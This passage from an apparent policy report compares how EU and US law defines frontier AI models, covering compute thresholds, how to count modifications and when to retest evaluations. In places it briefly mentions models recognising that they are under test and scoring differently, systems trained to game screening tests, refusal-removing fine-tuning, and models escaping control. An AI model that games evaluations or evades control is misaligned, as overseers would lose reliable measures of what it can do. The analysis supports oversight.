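In principle, designation addresses much of the criticism of compute thresholds. But someone at the Commission, or on the panel of scientists who can alert it, has to notice the model first. The annex also doesn't explain how to weigh a small number of parameters against a worrying benchmark result. More detail may be slow to arrive. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that moved the designation criteria down the Commission's list of work for the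 year.

### Comparing a model with the leaders

Comparing a model with the most advanced ones keeps the law current without defining AGI. The European Commission accepts that the required level will change as capabilities increase. Officials can look at the model's results on tests the leading models have taken, and at how far its training compute exceeds the threshold.

But a model doesn't become harmless when better ones overtake it. Suppose the best model of one year can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and two years later dozens of models are better. A new model that only equals the old leader could still guide a novice through making the pathogen, but it may no longer count as one of the most advanced, so its developer could try to rebut the presumption.

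The comparison makes more sense for cyberattacks. Defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an older model would exploit, so an attacker with an old model may become less dangerous over time. People's immune systems do not improve at that pace, so the same reasoning does not apply to biological attacks. A single relative standard for all risks will therefore be too lenient about some of them.

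Officials also need to know which models are the most advanced. If a company keeps its best model for internal use and discloses little about it, the most advanced models on record will be weaker than the most advanced ones that exist. Officials would then compare other models against too low a baseline and include more public models in the category, though this is a safer mistake than including too few.

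### The American threshold

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. The strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars but had little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and be subject only to the lighter duties.

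New York's RAISE Act originally differed in two important ways. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary by Maldonado, reports that the act required a training run to have cost at least $100 million in computation and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. In March 2026 legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois's SB 315 matches it, so developers have one definition in all three states.

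The American figure has a different legal role from the European one. In Europe, 10²⁵ creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and officials can also designate models that fall below it. In California, 10²⁶ is the definition, so a developer cannot exempt a model above it by proving that the model is mediocre, and officials cannot add a dangerous model that took 9 × 10²⁵. This makes the law predictable but inflexible near the line.

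SB 53 addresses dangerous abilities in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A large developer has to explain how it handles such risks, but they don't determine whether its model is a frontier model.

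The number came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had reached it at the time, and she finds no strong technical basis for it. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought that a small model could be dangerous if it specialised in certain subjects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws kept the larger number and dropped the threshold for biology.

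### Federal texts that mention AGI or superintelligence

Members of Congress have been more willing to use the term "AGI". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying how AGI might come about and what it would mean for the department. The term can stay fairly loose because the act puts no duty on developers of AGI.

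The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Because the system only has to match human performance, the definition is closer to what most researchers would call AGI, with added criteria for autonomy and potential self-modification.

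However, a developer would not have to work out whether its system met that definition. The bill requires testing of advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The government's testers would then look out for superintelligence in those systems. The bill's sponsors chose a threshold that developers can calculate in advance, even though they were clearly worried about general ability.

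A third text, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan draft from the House of Representatives. Maldonado reports that it defines a frontier model the same way California does. If Congress passed it in that form, the 10²⁶ threshold would apply nationwide.

### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, the calculation fits on one line:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, typically words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed for each parameter and each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

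The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the EU's figure but well under half of the American one, so EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California's law doesn't count it as a frontier model.

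For a hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 8.8 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Many developers save computation by dividing a network into parts and using only some of them for each token. The parameters used for a token are called active. The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If the hypothetical model had a trillion parameters in total and an official put that number into the formula, the answer would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, about twenty times too high and above both thresholds.

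A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples uses a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days and 10²⁶ in about 234. An inspector with a record of which chips ran and for how long could check the developer's estimate without access to the model.

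The Commission allows estimates a margin of 30% either way, so the true figure for a model reported at 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be as high as about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. If a company uses a model to write training text that it doesn't publish, the Commission also wants it to count the computation spent on the writing, even for text that it throws away. For example, the maker of the invented model might have used a 200-billion-parameter model to write five trillion tokens and kept only the best tenth for training. Writing takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so this would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to about 1.08 × 10²⁵, putting the model over the threshold.

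### Is compute a good signal?

The great advantage of measuring compute is that developers can estimate it early. *Recital 112* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory text, notes that they can know before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold, because they have to reserve large amounts of computing power in advance. The Commission expects an estimate even before the main training run starts, whereas capabilities can't be evaluated until there is a model to test. Compute also doesn't depend on which tasks an examiner picks or how hard she tries to get good results, while none of the definitions of AGI has fully solved the problems these choices create.

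*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, identifies compute trends as one of the more informative inputs to AI forecasts, because they follow from hardware economics and investors' willingness to risk money. But an industry-wide trend can be informative even if the figure for one model is misleading. The drafters of the EU's AI Act seem to have understood this, since *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and they wanted benchmarks to supplement it.

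The approximation gets worse as researchers find more efficient ways to train. If they halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train now will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below the EU's figure early in the fourth, though it will be just as dangerous. A fixed compute threshold is in effect a threshold on a developer's spending, and the same spending buys more ability each year.

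Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, widens the gap. A company might use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model for its own use, then distil it into a small model for sale using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The European Commission does not require developers to count the large model's training computation towards the small model's total. The small model therefore falls below both thresholds, though it may share much of what made the large one worrying. The large model exceeds both, but it may fall outside the EU definition of a general-purpose model if the company never puts it on the European market.

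The exclusion has some logic. If every small model's total included all of its teacher's compute, a simple program for sorting emails could be classed as a systemic risk because a giant model had written its training examples. New York's original approach was at least an attempt to deal with the problem, since it explicitly referred to distilled models. A better rule might depend on how much of the teacher's ability the student retains, but measuring that requires testing the student, which compute thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

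The count leaves out inference-time scaling, the extra computation that a model uses on each answer. When the invented 49-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, it uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP. A billion such answers use about as much computation as the European threshold. Maldonado makes this point about "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on this extra computation, and concludes that models with the same capabilities may end up under different rules.

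Compute can also overstate a model's ability, as with the speech transcriber or a badly managed training run that wastes half its compute. Underestimates are more troubling. Efficient training, distillation and long answers all make models more capable than an official would expect from their training compute, and developers have commercial reasons to pursue all three even if they aren't trying to avoid regulation.

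### How many models are above the lines?

A threshold that at first covers only a few exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the following months.

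Models have begun to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶ as well, though later. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. She cites Epoch projections of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure is less reliable because it depends on companies continuing to spend at an extraordinary rate for longer, but even half that number would mean about 100 "frontier" models.

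### Should the EU move its figure?

European governments were arguing about the threshold before the stricter rules first applied in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission could make the change alone by delegated act, and preferred to keep it separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

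Officials had plenty of technical advice. The EU's Joint Research Centre had assembled an international pool of experts, and one of the six reports it announced in October 2025 covered training compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). In February 2026 the Commission's internal list of priorities included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi found that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and he saw a conflict between adapting the law and keeping it predictable for companies.

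Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, though much of the debate assumes that updating it means raising it. Article 51 requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware lets more companies train models above 10²⁵, so a regulator who wants to cover only the leaders should raise the threshold. Better algorithms let companies build equally capable models with less compute, so a regulator who wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger should lower it. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold, while the worry about pathogens and cyberattacks supports lowering it.

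Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove Llama 3.1 and many similar models from the category, and few people would worry about most of them. But the Commission would also lose the early notice it now receives about new models in that range, including unusually efficient ones. It could keep a low threshold for a short notice containing an estimate and some test results, and reserve the expensive duties for models whose results justify them. The present rules partly do this by letting a developer rebut the presumption that its model belongs in the category, but the developer has to build a legal case to do so, and dozens may soon be building one.

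Maldonado would go further than SB 53, which requires only an annual reassessment. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She also wants the category to stay small, which can conflict with defining it by capability. If 60 models can help someone attack a power grid, a definition based on capability should cover all 60.

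### The thresholds developers set for themselves

For several years, the large AI companies have been writing capability-based definitions in documents that describe which abilities would make them add safeguards. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three fields. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

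| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
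| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Other companies set their thresholds differently. In the 2025 editions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic set its lower threshold for AI research at a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and its higher one at a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, the lower threshold was a model that could help people with basic technical training, and the higher one was a model that could help state weapons programmes of moderate means. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep investigating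 them. Two companies could therefore have had equally capable models in 2025 when only one had a cyber threshold to report.

These definitions are much closer to what regulators fear than a count of operations is, but many of their terms need interpretation. "Meaningful help" requires a comparison, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. OpenAI's framework compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and its researchers' productivity with their productivity in 2024. Fixed dates are a good idea because, if a company compared each new model with the previous year's tools, a novice could go from helpless to dangerous over five years without any single model adding enough help to cross the threshold.

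A regulator could adopt the thresholds but should be careful about who controls them, because the company writes the definition, runs the tests, interprets the results and may revise the document afterwards. The EU has moved some of this into a public text, a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to Maldonado's summary, the code concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for formal technical standards for these models and was pointing developers to the code instead.

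Unlike the other two fields, automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it is included because a system that speeds up AI development could bring the other dangers much sooner and leave less time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They suggest that governments reconsider their assumptions about slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or if a system can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

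The share of research that AI has automated is hard to measure. A model may write nine-tenths of a laboratory's code while staff still make every important decision, or it may write very little but come up with the one idea that saves a year. Developers can see which is happening, and Sarma and colleagues think outsiders would do far worse by guessing from indirect signs. But a developer may not want to publish evidence that would interest its competitors and alarm its regulator. Laboratories therefore need to agree on a common measure before the numbers become sensitive, though it may already be a little late to do so.

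### Could dangerous abilities come before general ones?

A law about AGI could apply too late if systems can do catastrophic harm without broad human-level ability. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed for systems that could create a pandemic or attack a power grid before AGI exists. There are good reasons to expect at least some dangers to come before AGI.

Most definitions of general intelligence require a system to be good at every skill they cover, but an attack requires only a few skills, and a human partner can supply any that the model lacks. For example, if a model is very good at finding software flaws but forgets everything between sessions, a criminal using it can keep notes. Training may also favour some dangerous skills, because reinforcement learning is most effective when a computer can check the result. A computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked, but no such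 check exists for good judgement about people.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-known case. The company limited access to vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because it feared criminal use and wanted to give defenders time to adapt. It could take this precaution without anyone settling whether Mythos was AGI. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* repeats a claim that people without formal security training had used Mythos to find flaws and build working attacks. That claim is second-hand and could be exaggerated, but Anthropic's decision to restrict a product it could have sold is harder to dismiss.

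However, Mythos's hacking ability seems to have come from its general skill with complicated software, since a model that can understand and modify such software can also find its weaknesses. Progress on ordinary programming tests would therefore have given regulators some early idea of what was coming, which they might have missed if they had watched only for successful attacks.

In biology the case for early danger is weaker. Making a pathogen involves physical work that can go wrong in ways written instructions don't cover, so a model that can answer every question in a virology exam may still not enable a novice to do anything in a laboratory. A threshold based on exam answers might therefore trigger too early. A threshold based on successful laboratory work would be more convincing, but testing it would take much longer and require someone to watch novices attempt the work, presumably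 with a harmless substitute for the pathogen.

The best argument for keeping some measure of general ability in the law is that a broadly capable system may cause a kind of harm that nobody had listed. The EU's criteria for designation already include autonomy, access to tools and the ability to learn new tasks, so officials there would have grounds to act on such a system if they knew about it.

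It is uncertain whether dangerous abilities will arrive before AGI or at the same time. If they come first, a regulator who waits for AGI will be late. If they arrive together, a regulator who tests for dangerous abilities will still find out at about the right moment. Specific dangers are therefore the better main trigger. Officials can use compute, which is easy to measure early, to choose which models to test, and a broader measure to catch dangers missing from their list.

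## When does an updated system count as a new one?

A law that requires companies to assess "a model" needs a rule for when an assessment stops being valid. Suppose a company tests a model in January, then trains it further, connects it to the web and gives it a memory, but still sells it under the same name in June. If the law treats it as the same model, the January results describe a product that customers no longer use. If the law treats every change as a new model, a company that updates weekly must do 52 assessments a year and has a reason to delay even safety fixes.

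### What each kind of change can do

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sorts changes by whether they alter the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards or human oversight.

Further post-training changes a model, and a small gain in reliability can make it much more likely to complete long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points.

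New tools and memory change what people can do with a model without changing the model itself. A model that forgets everything between sessions can't run a month-long project alone, but the same model with searchable notes might. A new harness can matter as much. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a small, old model running in a loop with permission to alter a database can act far more independently than the newest model used only to write text. They also argue that autonomy is a matter of structure, not degree. This seems too strong, because a loop that stops for approval at every step is much less autonomous than one that runs unattended for a week.

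A company can also loosen a system's filters or retrain it to refuse fewer requests. This may not increase the system's underlying ability, but it lets a malicious user get more help from it.

Swapping the underlying model can change every ability at once, some for the worse, while the product's name and interface stay the same. With continual learning, a system keeps adjusting itself from use, so there is no release date and no obvious version to test. Unless the company saves copies of the system as it changes, nobody can work out later when an ability appeared.

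Linking systems can create an ability that none of them has alone. If one system finds flaws in software and another writes working attacks, a short program that passes the first system's findings to the second may create a combined system more dangerous than either.

Companies often make several changes together, so it is hard to tell which one mattered. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a vending machine at the company's office and lost money. Months later Anthropic tried again with improved models and oversight tools, and with a second AI agent as chief executive. The results were much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console. Even without another update, an assessment at Anthropic's office would have been a poor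 guide to how the system would perform at the newspaper.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for changed systems and changed models. The rules for systems mainly cover "high-risk" ones, which are intended for sensitive uses such as ranking job applicants, or for safety functions in regulated products. The provider, the company legally responsible for such a system, must carry out a conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the Act's requirements.

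Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

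Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, and so does one that turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. According to Mondaq, amendments that took effect in July 2026 require the original provider to share technical documents with the new provider, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had expressly ruled out converting its system to high-risk use. The same amendments postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products, so there is little practice yet to show how officials will decide which changes count.

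Under the exception for planned changes, a system that keeps learning can alter its own behaviour without legally becoming new, as long as the provider has set out the changes in advance and assessed them. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment. An inspector can check whether a provider has kept to a plan for monthly retraining on the same kind of data, with accuracy staying within two points, but a plan for "improvements to the underlying model" could cover almost any change.

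In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a vendor sells a tool that ranks job applicants and later replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated the change in the initial assessment.

### The hospital and the assistant

Another of CERRE's cases shows how a planned update to one system can affect other, unchanged systems. A hospital uses four systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after surgery. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

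The vendor of A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared a plan for changes of this kind, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the risk scores that B and C now receive follow a different pattern from the ones their vendors validated them on, so C may perform worse even if A's new scores are correct. For example, A may now class a patient as low-risk when it used to class her as high-risk. C applies looser alarm limits to low-risk patients, so it may not sound an alarm for a change in her pulse that would have brought a nurse the week before.

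The Act covers cooperation between suppliers and monitoring after sale, but it is unclear how to apply the test for substantial modification when the risk comes from several systems working together. Only the hospital sees the whole chain, so it is the obvious party to retest it. Someone would first have to tell the hospital about each update, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify one another of modifications.

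The assistant is a harder case. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system for all its staff. Personnel employees rank candidates themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare applicants. It is already unclear whether this counts as using the system for hiring. The provider then adds planning, reasoning and access to outside tools. Once connected to the company's records, the assistant might now carry out part of a hiring process without being specifically asked to, while working on a broader request.

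Article 25 fits this case poorly because it applies when someone has changed a system's intended purpose, and nobody decided to use the assistant for hiring. The assistant also never had a conformity assessment, so there is no earlier baseline to compare it with. Gardhouse and colleagues trace this kind of difficulty to the assumption behind the whole Act that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards.

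### The same model for life

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a simpler approach for general-purpose models. A model's life begins with its large first training run, and it remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers merge, compress and distil models in ways that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

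A developer can't escape its duties by renaming a model or by arguing that the latest update was small. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the developer must keep assessing and reducing the model's risks for as long as it exists. If the model starts below the threshold for that category, the developer must keep adding up the compute used to train it. For example, if the first run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold and the developer must notify the Commission.

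The drawback of treating every update as part of the same model is that there is no obvious moment for a full reassessment. The Commission suggests lighter continuous checks and more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but its guidelines do not specify the intervals or list the decisions.

The approach may also give a stronger model more time to comply than a weaker one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. On a literal reading, a model released in early 2025 keeps that deadline even if its developer has since transformed it through post-training, while a weaker model launched in autumn 2025 had to comply at once.

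### The one-third rule

If another firm modifies the model, that firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The threshold is a fraction because further training takes more computation on a larger model. The usual formula estimates training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Dividing the modification's computation by the original's cancels the parameters and leaves the ratio of new tokens to original tokens. For ordinary training on text, a firm therefore exceeds the threshold when it uses more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1, that would be more than 5.2 trillion tokens. The token ratio is a less accurate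 guide for reinforcement learning, because the model also uses computation to produce the attempts it learns from.

Fine-tuning rarely comes near that amount. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". It is lenient so that firms can adapt models without heavy paperwork, and even a firm that meets the criterion has to document only its own modification. But if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce risk.

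The one-third threshold is a weak measure of how much a model's abilities have changed. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals might use a tiny fraction of the original computation, and adding new tools uses none. The Commission's underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a law-firm commentary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), describes the assessment as case by case. The Commission's FAQ, however, presents one-third more like a fixed line. Neither text binds a court, so a firm relying on the threshold alone would take some risk.

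### Four firms and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Four unrelated firms then modify it in turn, each building on the previous version and using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10% of the original training compute.

| Firm | Total compute afterwards (FLOP) | Its step as a share of the original | Its step as a share of the model it received | All modifications so far as a share of the original |
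|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 9.1% | 20% |
| C | 6.5 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 8.3% | 30% |
| D | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 7.7% | 40% |

No firm comes close to a third, so none becomes a provider under the Commission's indicative criterion. Together they have used 40%, which would have made a single firm a provider. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of unrelated firms, and they don't make clear whether the "original model" for Firm D is the first developer's version or Firm C's. Using Firm C's version makes each step look smaller, because the model it is compared with keeps growing.

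If the firms don't know how much computation the developer used and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model in the systemic-risk category is instead a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each firm used 5 × 10²⁴, so all four become providers. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore create duties for its customers, and two firms doing identical work can have different duties because only one of them knows or can estimate the developer's figure.

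It also matters who controls the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the firms fine-tune through the developer's online service and never hold the weights, the Commission may treat the developer as having modified the model. The whole chain would then count as one model, with one company responsible for it. The same is true if the developer makes all four updates itself.

The rules leave a gap when the firms hold their own copies. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should be able to foresee the effect of a 10% modification. It is much less plausible that it could foresee the combined effect of four, made by firms it may never have heard of. An official could still argue that Firm D's version differs significantly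 from the original, since the threshold is only indicative. But Firm D would reply, with some justification, that it did no more than Firm A.

### California's running total

Unlike the one-third rule, California's SB 53 adds together all the computing a developer uses to train and modify a model. Its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve is above the state's threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer in the example made all the updates itself, the total would reach 7 × 10²⁵ after four updates and exceed the threshold with the eleventh.

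The running total determines when a model first becomes a frontier model, but not when a model already above the threshold has changed enough to need new disclosures. SB 53 leaves that decision to large developers, each of which must publish how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough". Outsiders can read these criteria and compare companies, but a company whose criteria count few changes as substantial will seldom have to disclose anything between its scheduled reports.

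### Systems that change inside the company

A product on sale has some natural checkpoints, because customers want stable versions and companies announce new ones. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that systems for internal use often lack these checkpoints. A company can fine-tune such a system on its own code, give it access to more of the company's computers and connect it to other AI systems without releasing a new version. One assessed system can also become several, each adapted for a different team and changing separately.

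In their main example, a company assesses a system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, add tools and change how they work with it. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change immaterial, it never had to tell anyone. California's quarterly summaries on internal use would eventually cover the period, but without the underlying test data. The federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced is less suited to this case because it treats deployment as a single event, and a company can come to depend on an experimental tool without any such event.

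The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to tracking changes to a system directly. Developers that sign it agree to run lighter evaluations when training compute, the computation used to produce answers, or the system's tools and access change by set amounts. They must update their full report when they have reasonable grounds to believe a change has materially undermined their earlier case for the model's safety. Kwon and Casper object that the developer decides whether this has happened, and that it can consider each change in isolation.

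This argument is based on a reading of the laws, not on measurements of how fast internal systems change. Companies have some reason to keep internal tools stable too, since engineers will complain if their assistant's behaviour keeps changing. But only the company knows how often its system changes, so a regulator can't safely assume that it changes slowly.

The legal position is also unclear for a firm that modifies someone else's model and uses it only internally. According to CERRE, the Act's explanatory text suggests that the duties for general-purpose models normally don't apply to purely internal use, but can apply if the use is essential to a service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model is in the systemic-risk category. A back-office model could gradually become essential to a customer service without anyone deciding to make it so.

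Companies often test an updated model by giving it to a small share of users and comparing its results with those of the current model. CERRE points out that this could count either as research on an unreleased version, which is largely exempt from the Act, or as release of the modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act provides a supervised way to do such testing for high-risk systems, but there seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models.

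### What should trigger a reassessment?

A regulator could require reassessment at fixed intervals, after a certain amount of additional training, or when a system's abilities change.

Testing at fixed intervals is the easiest option to administer. Everyone knows the date, and a company can't avoid a test by describing its changes as minor. But companies must pay to test systems that haven't changed, while systems that improve quickly soon exceed their last test results. Suppose the length of task that a system can complete doubles every four months. It could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its last result indicated just before a quarterly test, and eight times as long just before an annual one. A company could also make its largest changes the week after each test.

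A trigger based on training compute depends on what the company does, and an inspector can check it against hardware records. It puts little burden on firms that make small changes. But it misses every improvement from tools, memory and harnesses, and it can require a full assessment after a long training run that only added a language such as Icelandic. Kwon and Casper mention limits on the total computation that an internal system uses while running. Such limits would be hard to game and would detect heavy use, although heavy use is not necessarily dangerous.

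Adding up successive modifications would close the gap in the four-firm example, but it would create a dispute about who should pay for the new assessment. If the total is counted from the last full assessment, it passes the threshold when Firm D raises it from 30% to 40%, so Firm D would have to pay to assess changes made mostly by other firms. The original developer could pay instead, but it has no control over those firms. Either way, each firm would need to pass on a record of the computation used so far, which the present guidelines don't require.

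Capability-based triggers address what regulators worry about, and they work whether the improvement came from training or from a new tool. But someone must test the system to find out whether it needs a full assessment. A short screening test after each significant change would reduce the cost, with a full assessment only if the score rises enough. Companies may train their systems to do well or badly on a known screening test, so the regulator would have to keep changing it. A short test will also miss abilities that nobody thought to include.

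The baseline can matter as much as the trigger. In the earlier example of a system whose failures fell by a fifth with each update, a 20-point rule never applied because officials compared each version only with the one before. If they measure from the last full assessment instead, the rule applies at the second update, when the total gain is almost 29 points.

Similarly, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates to a high-risk system in the EU adds up to a substantial modification. It is cautious about the idea because of the extra burden, and wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, and companies of that kind would bear much of the burden. The worry is still reasonable, because a firm that faces a full assessment for every repair will make fewer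 repairs.

A workable rule would probably combine the triggers. The company would run a short test after any large change to the model, its tools or its harness, and pay for a full assessment if the results differed enough from those of the last full assessment. A maximum interval between full assessments, perhaps a year for ordinary products and three months for the most capable internal systems, would cover changes the short test missed. The company would also have to keep a copy of each fully assessed version, including its tools and instructions, so an inspector could run the old and new systems on the same tasks.

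## How precisely can tests locate a threshold?

A rule that depends on a system's abilities needs a test that can place the system above or below a threshold. Testers can often do this confidently when the system is far from the threshold, but near it, a few lucky attempts or a different harness may change the result.

### From a feared outcome to a verdict

An evaluation starts from a feared outcome, such as criminals using AI to take over company networks. The testers have to decide what ability this would require, and they might choose the ability to carry out a long attack without human help. They are then assuming that a system without this ability is safe, but a criminal who knows something about hacking might need AI for only half the attack.

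Next they choose tasks to represent the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. The testers assume that success in the simulation would carry over to real networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI is cautious about this assumption because the simulation has no active defenders, lacks common security tools and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

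The testers then try to elicit the model's best performance by giving it a suitable harness and a large token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so AISI expects the model would have done better with more tokens. A score can also be too low if the elicitation is weak or the model recognises that it is being tested.

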